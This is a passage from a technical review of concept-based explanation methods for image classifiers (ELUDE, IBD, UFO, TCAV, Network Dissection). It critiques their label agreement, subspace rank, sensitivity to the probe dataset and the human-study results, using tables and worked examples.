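For comparison, the ELUDE paper trains a new linear layer, with no limit on its rank, to predict the network's classes from f(x) on the same pictures. It treats this layer's label agreement as an upper bound.

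| Classes | Concepts only | Concepts and subspace | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.7%, with 6 concepts | not needed | 97.7% |
| 16 | 46.2%, with 29 concepts | over 70% at rank 4, over 75% at rank 8 | 78.0% |
| 365 | not stated | over 65% at rank 32, over 70% at rank 64 | not stated |

The bound depends on the probe data as well as on the network. The last layer of the 365-class network is linear, so a copy of it would agree with the network on every picture. A layer trained from scratch agrees on fewer because it has only 11,839 pictures to learn from, and they come from a different collection than the network's training pictures.

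For two classes, the explanation is short enough to check by hand. Positive weights count towards "outdoor" and negative weights towards "indoor":

| sky | floor | tree | wall | building | ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.14 | −1.59 | +1.44 | −1.32 | +0.87 | −0.61 |

Without the constant term, a street with sky, a tree, a building and a garden wall scores 2.14 + 1.44 + 0.87 − 1.32 = 3.13, which points to "outdoor". A room with a floor, a wall, a ceiling and some sky in the window scores −1.38, which points to "indoor".

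With 16 classes, the concepts alone reproduced 46.2% of the network's predictions on average, but the share varied widely between classes. It was 99.0% for "home/hotel", 93.5% for commercial buildings and towns, 60.6% for water, ice and snow, and 40.2% for forests, fields and jungles. For five other classes it was between 3.2% and 14.2%, and for the remaining seven it was zero. The unweighted average over the 16 classes is only 21%.

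Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the differences may arise because ADE20k has more pictures of some categories, such as "home/hotel", than others. The sparsity penalty would make this worse, since a concept that helps with a rare category improves the overall fit only slightly, perhaps by less than the penalty for using it. For indoor sports and leisure, the only concept with a non-zero weight is "sky", which lowers the score when present but cannot distinguish a gym from a bedroom.

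The results for 365 classes are similarly uneven. The network predicted 121 of the scenes more than 25 times each on the ADE20k pictures. The concepts alone reproduced none of the predictions for 46 of these scenes, and more than 80% for eight: home offices, bedrooms, kitchens, dining rooms, bathrooms, highways, streets and skyscrapers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that labelled concepts explain less of a model as it becomes more complex. But the three tasks use the same kind of network trained on the same scenes and differ mainly in the number of classes. Label agreement is easier to achieve with two classes than with 365, regardless of what the network computes internally. The paper also doesn't report how often always answering "home/hotel" would match the network's output, a useful baseline for the 46.2%.

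More seriously, the first step uses only the human labels and the network's answers, not its activations, so two networks that give the same answers get the same W_A. If one network recognised outdoor scenes by the sky and another by the colour of daylight, but they gave the same answer for every picture, ELUDE would give both the weight of +2.14 for "sky". High label agreement therefore shows that the concepts summarise the network's decisions on these pictures well, but it isn't evidence that the network detects or uses them.

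### Choosing the rank

A higher rank lets the explanation match more predictions but leaves more directions to interpret. Ramaswamy and colleagues choose the rank with the rule

r ≈ r_all − r_A

where r_all is the smallest rank at which the activations can imitate the network without any help from the concepts, and r_A is the number of concepts with non-zero weights. The idea is that each concept in use saves one direction. In practice they round the result to a nearby power of 2.

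For 16 categories, r_all was 32 and r_A was 29, so the rule suggests a rank of 3. Rank 4 gave over 70% label agreement, but agreement came close to the 78.0% bound only at rank 8, where the results for individual categories also began to level off. The ELUDE paper suggests that the 29 concepts may not cover all 16 categories, so the neglected ones need more directions.

The rule has a deeper problem: both numbers exceed the maximum possible rank. A linear model with 16 outputs has one weight vector per class, and 16 vectors span at most 16 dimensions. A rank of 32 therefore cannot produce any class scores that a rank of 16 could not. If 32 worked better in practice, the reason must lie in the training, which may find a good solution more easily with spare directions. The weights of the 29 concepts also form a matrix with 16 columns, so the concepts can replace at most 16 independent directions,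 and fewer if several of them affect the classes in similar ways.

A rank of 8 is a very large reduction from the layer's 512 units, but it is half of the 16 dimensions that any linear explanation of 16 classes could use. The result for 365 classes is stronger by the second comparison, since 64 of a possible 365 dimensions were enough for over 70% agreement.

### Two bird classifiers

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to a concept bottleneck model, a network designed to predict a set of labelled concepts first and then compute the class from those predictions alone. They used a published model that recognises 200 kinds of bird from 112 attributes, such as throat colour or bill shape, and compared it with a standard ResNet18 trained on the same birds.

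The attributes explained 29.4% of the bottleneck model's predictions and 26.6% of the standard network's. Explaining more than 80% required adding a subspace of rank 8 for the bottleneck model (16 in the paper's introduction) and rank 32 for the standard network. The ELUDE paper interprets both differences as signs that the standard network relies less on the attributes.

The first difference is weak evidence, because 2.8 percentage points correspond to only about 32 of the roughly 1,159 test pictures. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. The difference in rank is larger, but the two explanations apply to different layers. In the standard network, f(x) has 512 entries, while in the bottleneck model it is the 112 attribute predictions, from which the model computes the class directly.

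The figure of 29.4% is surprisingly low for a model that computes the class only from concept predictions. It is low because ELUDE gets a label of 1 or 0 for "black throat", while the model's last step gets a continuous prediction that can also carry information such as how black the throat is or which species it resembles. The bottleneck model's accuracy had fallen significantly when its developers squeezed these predictions towards 0 and 1. So the result shows that the model's concept units contain more information than their names suggest, not that 70% of its decisions bypass the concepts.

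A comparison of weights supports this. For each species, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the ten attributes with the largest weights in ELUDE's explanation and the ten with the largest weights in the bottleneck model's own last layer. On average, only two attributes appeared in both sets.

The explanations of the two networks, by contrast, are very similar, even though only one network has to pass its evidence through attribute predictions. For each network, the paper lists the ten attributes that appear most often among the top ten for a species. Nine attributes are on both lists, including buff eyes, an orange bill and a swallow-like shape. One would expect this overlap if the attribute weights depend mainly on how the labels relate to the species.

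### Using one subspace for several classifiers

If the subspace captures visual information that the labels lack, it might help explain other classifiers that use the same activations. Developers create such classifiers in transfer learning by keeping a trained network and replacing only its last layer.

To simulate it, Ramaswamy and colleagues split the last layer of the 365-class network into 16 smaller classifiers, one for each scene category. The "home/hotel" classifier, for example, only distinguishes between bedrooms, kitchens and other scenes in that category. They dropped two classifiers that gave almost every picture the same answer and explained the other 14 with four kinds of subspace: one trained separately for each classifier, one trained for all 14 together, the one from the 16-category task, and a random one. When classifiers share a subspace, they all use the same U, but each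 has its own W_A and V.

The subspace from the 16-category task did much better than the random one but worse than subspaces trained for the individual classifiers. ELUDE also trained a shared subspace on some of the 14 classifiers and used it to explain the others. A rank-64 subspace trained on only three classifiers worked about as well as a rank-16 subspace trained on all 14, so the transfer succeeded, but with four times as many directions.

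All 14 classifiers come from the same network and use the same 512 units, so these experiments don't test transfer between networks. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. Some directions in a layer vary much more between pictures than others, and a subspace made of the most variable ones would probably do better than a random one, even if it were chosen without any information about the classes. A comparison with such a subspace would show how much of the benefit comes from ELUDE's objective.

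### ELUDE and IBD on the same scenes

To compare ELUDE directly with IBD, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it the same 660 Broden concepts and listed the six most important ones for each of six scenes chosen at random. The table groups these concepts by whether both methods selected them.

| Scene | Both methods | IBD only | ELUDE only |
|---|---|---|---|
| indoor movie theater | silver screen, stage, seat | television stand, barrels, TV monitor | microphone, windowpane, curtain |
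| embassy | none | streetlight, windows, balcony, curb, mosque, slats | building, stairway, box, board, hedge, floor |
| jail cell | grille door | cage, toilet, vent, ticket window, water tank | bar, painting, sink, bed, sky |
| auditorium | stage, seat | silver screen, barrels, stalls, grandstand | painting, piano, spotlight, cabinet |
| science museum | case | wing, drawing, skeleton, video player, bell | pedestal, step, windowpane, ceiling, sky |
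| indoor booth | pedestal | poster, partition, sales booth, silver screen, jacket | podium, briefcase, spotlight, windowpane, person |

The ELUDE paper states that the important concepts with positive weights tend to agree between ELUDE and IBD, but the two methods share only 8 of the 36 entries. ELUDE's lists include concepts with negative weights, presumably "sky" for the jail cell, which IBD cannot select. Even if a third of ELUDE's entries were negative, the methods would agree on only 8 of the other 24.

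The lists differ partly because the two methods represent concepts differently. IBD represents "skeleton" by a direction in the network, which gives every picture a graded value, even those without a skeleton. ELUDE uses only the label. If a concept is rare, its label is 0 for almost every picture, so a weight on it would affect very few predictions. ELUDE therefore favours common concepts such as floors, windowpanes and sky. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) confirmed this pattern in *UFO*, where explanations based on true labels selected concepts that were typically more frequent, larger and easier to learn than those selected from the network's concept scores.

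*UFO*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, puts Network Dissection, IBD and ELUDE into a common framework. In this framework, an explanation can use a function from activations to concepts, a function from concepts to class scores, or both. ELUDE uses human labels in place of the first function. With the framework, researchers can change one choice at a time and see which concepts the explanation selects.

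ELUDE imitates only the predicted class, but an explanation can also imitate the full list of class scores, and this choice greatly affects which concepts appear important. With human labels as input, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the top three concepts for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (with a negative weight) and "pillow" when the explanation imitated the scores. When it imitated only the predicted class, they were "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Across the six combinations of settings they tried on the 365-class network, two explanations typically shared only one of their ten most important concepts.

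They also measured the average distance between the network's scores and the explanation's. For explanations with human labels, imitating only the predicted class increased this distance from 2.95 to 12.59 for 16 categories and from 4.12 to 60.43 for the 20 most common of the 365 scenes. An explanation that imitates only the class need not keep its scores on the same scale as the network's, so the second increase doesn't mean that the predictions were fifteen times worse. Doubling all of an explanation's scores, for instance, would change the distance but none of the predicted classes.

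The explanations agreed better when *UFO* matched ELUDE's settings as closely as possible. They shared more concepts for scene categories that were more common in the probe dataset, but differed for rare ones even though the objectives were almost identical. ELUDE's lists are therefore less reliable for uncommon scenes, which probably include embassies and jail cells, than for bedrooms and kitchens.

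Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared IBD with a version of *UFO* that allows negative weights. The two methods generally selected different concepts. For "kitchen", IBD selected "stove", "refrigerator" and "kitchen island", among others, while *UFO* selected "grandstand", "coffee maker" and "backpack". "Coffee maker" was important for 11 of the 20 scenes in the comparison, including "crosswalk" and "highway". Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the difference to IBD's rule against negative weights. This may be the main cause, but *UFO* also had to explain all the scenes with the same 32 concepts, whereas IBD could choose different ones for each scene. Sharing concepts across such different scenes would produce odd lists even without negative weights.

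### What each method leaves over

The two remainders are hard to compare because they have different forms. IBD's residual is the part of the network's own weights that the concepts don't account for, so the concepts and residual together always give the exact class score. Each class has its own residual vector, and in a ResNet18 the residuals of 365 classes can span up to 365 dimensions. ELUDE limits the remainders of all classes to r shared dimensions, but it doesn't reproduce the network's output exactly. Even at r = 64, its prediction differs from the network's on up to 30% of the pictures.

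IBD computes its concept contributions from the activations, so it can explain any new picture. ELUDE requires someone to label the concepts in the new picture first. But IBD depends on the quality of its concept vectors, which may respond to the wrong things, as the "airplane" vector possibly did for a crosswalk. ELUDE's human labels avoid this type of error.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not compute a common score for IBD and ELUDE. They could have measured IBD's label agreement by removing all the residuals and checking how often the remaining concept contributions gave the same class as the network. *UFO* did not provide a common score either, since it compared the two methods only by the concepts they selected.

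*ELUDE* makes its only numerical comparison in a footnote defending the upper bound of 78.0%. According to the footnote, Network Dissection and IBD can explain only 52.9% and 65.9% of a network's neurons, respectively. The IBD figure is a misreading, because Zhou and colleagues reported 65.9% as the mean residual, the part that their concepts leave unexplained. It is also not a share of neurons and isn't comparable with label agreement.

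The origin of the 52.9% is unclear. The footnote cites the 2017 conference paper by Bau and colleagues, but the number doesn't appear in the text of that paper or of the longer paper by Zhou and colleagues. The closest figures in the longer paper are 54.4% and 52.7%, the shares of units in an AlexNet layer that kept their concept when training continued on a different dataset. These figures measure how stable the labels are, not how much of the network they explain. The 52.9% cannot be a share of that layer's 256 units, because 135 units would be 52.7% and 136 would be 53.1%. It would fit 271 out of 512 units, the width of the last convolutional layer in a VGG16 or a ResNet18, so someone may have counted labelled units in one of those networks.

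### Why the axes of the subspace have no fixed meaning

To find out what the subspace contains, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the pictures that activated each of its directions (the rows of U) most and least. With 16 classes and a rank of 1 or 2, they saw no clear theme. At rank 4, the pictures that activated the first direction most appeared to show "castle-like buildings", and those that activated the second direction least showed people eating. At rank 8, they found directions for shop windows and golf courses. They propose labelling such themes and adding them to the list of concepts, which would reduce the rank of the remainder.

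But the objective does not determine these directions. Let M be any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns. Replace U with MU and V with M⁻ᵀV, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of M. The remainder's contribution to the class scores becomes

(M⁻ᵀV)ᵀ (MU) f(x) = Vᵀ M⁻¹ M U f(x) = Vᵀ U f(x)

which is the same as before for every picture. The predictions and the value of the objective don't change, but every row of U may now point somewhere else.

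An invented example with r = 2 shows how this changes which pictures rank highest on each axis. In the original version, the first axis adds its value to the "cultural/historical" score and the second adds its value to the "shopping/dining" score. In the new version, the first axis is the sum of those two values and the second is their difference.

| Picture | Original axes | New axes | Score for cultural/historical | Score for shopping/dining |
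|---|---|---|---|---|
| castle | (5, 0) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| old market hall | (4, 4) | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| supermarket | (0, 5) | (5, −5) | 0 | 5 |

The new weights are (0.5, 0.5) for "cultural/historical" and (0.5, −0.5) for "shopping/dining". They give the same scores from the new coordinates, so the new version is as correct as the original. One might call the first axis the castle direction in the original version because the castle is at the top of it, but in the new version the market hall is at the top of that axis and the castle is at the top of the second.

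The same kind of rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80% in the experiment by Bau and colleagues, but there the network applies a ReLU to each unit separately, which gives the original axes a special status. Nothing in ELUDE acts on the rows of U separately. A penalty on the squared size of the weights in U and V would rule out stretching but leave every rotation equally good. Adam, the algorithm that trains U and V, adjusts each weight separately and might make some axes more likely than others, but this bias would come from the algorithm and not from the network.

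Szegedy and colleagues found that even random directions can look meaningful when one inspects their top pictures. Top pictures are also open to interpretation. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe those for the first direction as castle-like buildings in one passage and as monuments in another. Retraining the subspace from different starting weights would be a simple check of whether a castle direction reappears.

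Some of their other results don't have this problem. For each category, they also looked at the pictures with the highest score from the remainder, VᵀU f(x), which is the same for every choice of M. The pictures for "shopping/dining" showed shop windows, which may point to a missing concept. Those for indoor cultural scenes showed galleries, which are simply a subtype of the category.

### The remainder can contain labelled concepts

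Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the subspace as holding information that is absent from the labels, but their objective doesn't enforce this. The second step optimises U and V only to improve the predictions, with no penalty for a direction that detects beds when "bed" is already a labelled concept.

It may even encourage such overlap. The penalty in the first step shrinks the concept weights. Suppose the best weight of "bed" for the category "home/hotel" would be 3, but the penalty reduces it to 1. W_A is fixed in the second step, so only a direction in the activations that responds to beds can add the missing 2. The remainder may likewise have to supply the 83 of the 112 labelled concepts that the penalty removed from the 16-class explanation.

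IBD has a partial safeguard against this. Least squares makes the residual perpendicular to every concept vector that receives a positive coefficient, so the residual cannot contain a multiple of any of those vectors. The residual and the concepts can still be statistically dependent, because values along perpendicular directions can rise and fall together across pictures.

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network and for the remainder, marked the top 25% of each, and measured the overlap with the outlines of objects. The mean IoU was 8.8% for the network and 6.5% for the remainder. The remainder's heatmaps overlapped less than the network's for 21 of the 29 objects, so the remainder seems to rely less on labelled objects and more on their surroundings.

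The reduction is only about a quarter, though. The remainder focused more than the network did on some objects, mostly background surfaces such as walls, sky, floors and ceilings. The first step uses these concepts most, with at least one of "wall", "floor" and "sky" among the most important concepts for each of the 16 categories. The heatmaps can't show whether the remainder detects the wall itself or something unlabelled about it, such as its wallpaper. Training a classifier to predict each concept label from U f(x) would test this more directly. If it could predict the "wall" label as accurately from the remainder as from the full activation vector, the subspace would also contain labelled information.

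In the bird experiment with the concept bottleneck model, some overlap is certain because all 112 entries of f(x) are predictions of labelled attributes. Each of the eight directions that ELUDE adds is therefore a weighted combination of units that already have names. At rank 4, some directions picked out single species, such as the rock wren and the scissor-tailed flycatcher, which had never been predicted correctly from the attribute labels alone. The unlabelled part of this explanation consists of the differences between the attributes that the network predicted and those that people marked, combined to best identify the species.

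## Tests of the concept labels and of human readers, 2022 to 2026

All the methods so far rely on labelled pictures to identify what a unit or direction represents, and on a reader who can use the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested both in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, asking whether different labelled pictures would give a similar explanation, whether a concept is easier to learn than the class it explains, and how many concepts people can handle.

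### One network, two probe datasets

They explained a ResNet18 trained on 365 kinds of scene twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both datasets belong to Broden and have labels for objects and parts. The network was the same, so any difference between the explanations comes from the pictures and their labels.

Network Dissection found a label for 123 of the last layer's units with each of the two datasets. The two labels were very different for 60 of these units (49%) according to the paper's main text, but for 69 (56%) according to the appendix and its tables.

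| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | runway (0.071) | airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |

The count involves some judgement. The paper treats "runway" and "airplane" as similar, but "car" and "bus" as different.

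A unit may respond to several things, only some of which appear in each dataset. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each of the 69 units on both of its labels within the same dataset. Only 7 units passed the cut-off of 0.04 for both labels, so they concluded that units responding to several things do not explain the result.

This check would miss many units that respond to both concepts. If horses cover 0.01% of the pixels in ADE20k, a unit that fires on 0.5% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU above 0.02 with "horse", even if it fires on every horse. The two datasets also use different words for some concepts. In Pascal, 18 of the 69 units have the label "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 have an IoU of 0.0 with that word in ADE20k. But the ADE20k labels elsewhere in the same tables are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so the zeros may only mean that ADE20k doesn't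 use Pascal's word.

Unit 239 may therefore respond to both pool tables and horses. Its label is the concept that best matches its strongest responses to one collection of pictures, so another collection can produce a different label, and both can be correct. For a network that classifies scenes, the label from scene pictures is probably more useful.

Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's answers from human labels alone, much as in the first step of ELUDE. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. For a cornfield, the top concepts with Pascal included "dog". Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pictures that the network assigns to the same class also differ between the datasets. Pascal's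 bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room around it.

The comparison of concept activation vectors covered 32 concepts that are common in the two datasets combined. The classifiers worked well, with a mean AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.078 according to the text, or 0.087 according to the table. "Ceiling" had the highest similarity, 0.267, and "rock" had −0.024. Two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so the average pair was only slightly more alike than two random directions.

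Two concept vectors with a low similarity can still rank pictures in almost the same order. Suppose unit 1 varies between 0 and 5 across pictures, while unit 2 never varies by more than 0.01. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995) then give nearly the same ranking, although their similarity is 0.1. But if the gradient of the class score is (1, −1), the directional derivative is 1 along the first vector and −0.9 along the second, so TCAV would report opposite effects for two equally good detectors. IBD also depends on direction, because it compares concept vectors with class weight vectors. The low similarities are therefore a problem for both methods, even if the vectors agree on which pictures show the concept.

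Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure this, they retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset, using the network's own predictions as the target. The new layer's labels agreed with the network's 75.7% of the time for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. They take this as a sign that ADE20k is closer to the training data, though the new layer also had nearly twice as many pictures to learn from in ADE20k.

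Taking more pictures from the same source does not remove this dependence. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves, under mild conditions, that the variance of a concept activation vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison pictures. Experiments on pictures, text and tables agreed with the proof. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew, because some pictures have a derivative so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign. Averaging the scores of several runs with fewer pictures each reduces this variance more effectively. All the runs still draw on the same collection, though, so an average over Pascal pictures can be stable and still differ from the average over ADE20k.

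Explanations do not always agree even within one dataset. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares the most frequent explanations from two separate subsets of the same pictures. Longer explanations tended to agree less, partly because the measure counts two sets of concepts as different even if they differ by only one concept. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) repeats the explanation of the same retinal image under identical settings. With a vision-language model, the most reproducible concept was the optic disc on two datasets and lesions on two others.

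### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then uses it to recognise the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the last-layer features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, and compared each classifier's score with the scene network's score for each class.

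The score was normalised average precision. Precision is the share of the accepted pictures that really show the concept, and average precision summarises it over all cut-offs. It depends on the classifier's hit rate R, its false-alarm rate F and the share b of pictures with the concept:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

Normalisation sets b to the same value for every concept and class, here 1/365. The median normalised score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For birds, with b = 1/200, it was 2.3% for the 112 attributes and 65.9% for the species.

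The 7.6% is far below the mean average precision of 0.784 that Zhou and colleagues reported for IBD's concept classifiers in a ResNet18, but much of the gap could come from b, the share of examples that are positive. A classifier with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of 12% when b is 1/365, but 71% when there are 20 negative examples for each positive one, the ratio that IBD used in training. If IBD's test data had a similar mix, the two figures could describe classifiers of similar quality. The 7.6% is also far above chance, since random guessing would score about 0.3% on the normalised measure.

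The studies differ in other ways. IBD used 660 objects and parts, mined hard negatives, and classified single grid positions from pixel labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues classified whole pictures from features averaged over the grid. Averaging makes a small object, such as a light switch in one corner, hard to detect. They used an ImageNet network instead of the scene network, but report that this made no significant difference. The 0.784 is a mean, and the 7.6% is a median.

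They then looked at the five strongest IBD concepts for each of ten randomly chosen scenes. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they explained, and every scene had at least one such concept. Here are six of the scenes, with normalised average precision in per cent.

| Scene | Concepts easier than the scene | Concepts harder than the scene |
|---|---|---|
| art gallery (27.4) | binder (42.6) | drawing (10.8), painting (10.5), frame (2.5), sculpture (0.7) |
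| bathroom (43.3) | none | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| kitchen (33.9) | none | work surface (24.8), stove (18.2), cabinet (10.3), refrigerator (8.8), doorframe (2.8) |
| physics laboratory (17.1) | computer (25.4) | machine (4.5), monitor device (3.3), bicycle (1.7), sewing machine (1.5) |
| indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5) | patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |
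| water park (38.3) | roller coaster (73.0), hot tub (59.1), playground (44.9) | ride (38.0), swimming pool (36.7) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. In this table, that rule would remove paintings and sculptures from the explanation of the art gallery but keep the binder. It would leave shanties as the only explanation for the indoor store, and no explanation for the kitchen or the bathroom. Some high scores may also be based on very few test pictures, since a concept needed only slightly more than 10 positive examples to be included.

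The reasoning behind the rule also has a gap, because a class can be easier to recognise than any of the concepts that identify it. Suppose every kitchen contains the same five objects, which appear nowhere else. A detector for each object fires on 50% of the pictures with the object and 10% of the others, and the detectors make their errors independently. If one picture in 365 shows a kitchen, each detector has a precision of 1.4%. A network that labels a picture "kitchen" when at least three detectors fire finds half of the kitchens but mislabels only 0.9% of the other pictures, so its precision is 14%. By this measure, the class is ten times easier to recognise than any of the five objects, even though the network recognises it entirely from them.

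A low score is still a reason to distrust the label, whatever the class's score. If a classifier for "toilet" detects few toilets, its vector may mostly represent tiles and white surfaces, and the explanation of "bathroom" would then amount to "looks like a bathroom". This can happen even when the score is high. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues had trained classifiers to detect horses without labelling any horse as a horse. They also tested ordinary vectors on pictures in which they replaced everything around the object with a random background, a test on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

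| How they trained the vector | Accuracy, normal pictures | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Share of positive evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| picture labels, separate weights at each position | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| picture labels, one weight per unit | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| outlines, separate weights at each position | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| outlines, one weight per unit | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

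Part of the drop may occur because an object pasted onto a random background looks unnatural. But the vectors trained on outlines lost much less on the same pictures, so the others must have relied more on the surroundings. IBD's training is closest to that in the last row, which had the best result on new backgrounds, and IBD also used hard negatives. Even so, that result, 60.7%, is not far above guessing, and more than three quarters of the positive evidence lay outside the object.

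### Layers, related concepts and position

In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues examined three further reasons why a concept vector might mislead. To know the right answers, they built Elements, a set of synthetic pictures in which they could control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object.

Vectors from different layers do not necessarily represent the same aspect of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding a vector in one layer can have the same effect as adding a fixed vector in a later layer, for all pictures, only if the layers in between compute a linear function or the sum of a linear function and one that repeats along the first vector. A single ReLU violates this condition, since adding 2 to an input of 1 raises the output by 2, but adding 2 to an input of −3 leaves it at 0.

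The effect on TCAV was usually moderate. Each pair of a concept and a class received a score from 0, if the layers were evenly split between a positive and a negative effect, to 1, if all layers agreed. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 for a ResNet50 on ImageNet. However, 23% of the pairs on Elements and 14% of those on ImageNet scored 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. The accuracy of the concept classifiers did not show which layers to trust. Classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested, but only a late layer indicated that stripes count towards "tiger" and "leopard". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues likewise found several late layers in which a "dog" vector had no special effect on the scores of dog breeds.

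The second problem is that one vector can represent several related concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. One class was "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. The TCAV score for "red" was high for this class, but it was not high in a version without the link between red and triangles. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour. They attribute the high score to the overlap between the concept vectors.

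The overlap may well be the cause, but perfect accuracy is not strong evidence for it. Red is a reliable sign of a triangle in this dataset, so a network could use it as extra evidence while still recognising triangles of other colours. Pictures of red striped squares, which never occurred in training, would help distinguish the two explanations. IBD has the same difficulty, because the contribution it attributes to "red" is mislabelled if the "red" vector partly represents triangles.

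The third problem is that a concept's vector can depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. When the pictures showed stripes only on the left, the vector's weights were concentrated on the left of the grid. This can be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often had no significant effect. Methods with one weight per unit, such as Net2Vec and IBD, cannot produce position-specific vectors.

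Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma and tested it for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular blood vessels. The concept classifiers were only 50 to 65% accurate with random skin pictures as negative examples. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign, but the vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both had the same negative examples. The TCAV scores looked sensible, with irregular signs counting towards melanoma, and many were consistent across layers, but Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of vectors gives meaningful scores.

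### How many concepts people can use

The 2018 Mechanical Turk ratings measured whether IBD's explanations seemed reasonable. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people could use an explanation to work out a network's answer. They showed 125 Mechanical Turk participants a picture and a list of concepts, and the participants ticked the concepts they could see. Four explanations appeared below the list, for scenes labelled only A, B, C and D. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts, and its score changed as the participant ticked them. The participant then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted.

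A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts. The table gives means and standard deviations, except for time, which is given as a median.

| Explanation | Participants | Visible concepts recognised | Correct network output | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 | 27.5 s |
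| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 | 46.2 s |
| example pictures | 25 | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 | 11.6 s |

Recognition was 14.9 points lower with 32 concepts than with 8. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the standard error of this difference is about 6.5, so the fall is probably real. But the longer lists also contained different concepts. One list of 32 included "ashcan", "awning" and "spotlight", which are harder to spot than a wall or the sky. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require testing the same eight concepts alone and within a longer list.

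Missing these extra concepts had little effect on the answers, probably because many of them have small weights. In the list with the ashcan, for example, a skyscraper changed one scene's score by 2.73 points, while a bag changed another's by 0.26.

The advantage of 8 concepts over example pictures is 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 7.7. The study is too small to show whether concepts help more than examples, and a benefit of 15 points would be compatible with the data. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the concept figure is based on the scene that scores highest given the participant's ticks, while the example-picture figure is based on the scene the participant chose.

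Participants given either kind of explanation scored much higher than the 25% expected from guessing. Because the names of the scenes were hidden, participants couldn't recognise a kitchen and answer "kitchen", but they also couldn't use knowledge that real readers have, such as that stoves belong in kitchens. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed only pictures for which the explanation matches the network if every concept is ticked correctly, which favoured the concepts. A participant who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so all the errors in the concept groups came from ticking the wrong concepts.

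In the second part, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts match the network, and chose the length they preferred. Of the participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21%), and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore set an upper limit of 32 concepts. This limit reflects preference, since nobody had to work with 64 concepts, and it depends on how much accuracy each additional concept adds for this network. Most participants knew little about machine learning, rating their experience at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for errors might accept longer explanations.

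The times and errors in the table apply directly to explanations based on human labels, such as the first step of ELUDE, but not to IBD, because people reading its explanations don't have to look for the concepts themselves.

Later studies of text classifiers suggest ways to improve such tests. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified each text without an explanation and then used one to predict the classifier's answer. The first step gives a baseline when participants know the names of the classes. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models, which allows much larger experiments, but it treats the results only as an approximation and a reason to invest in studies with people. A language model given a list of concepts and their weights would also skip finding the concepts in the picture,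 the step at which the participants of Ramaswamy and colleagues made their errors.

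## Concept subspaces found without labels, 2020 to 2026

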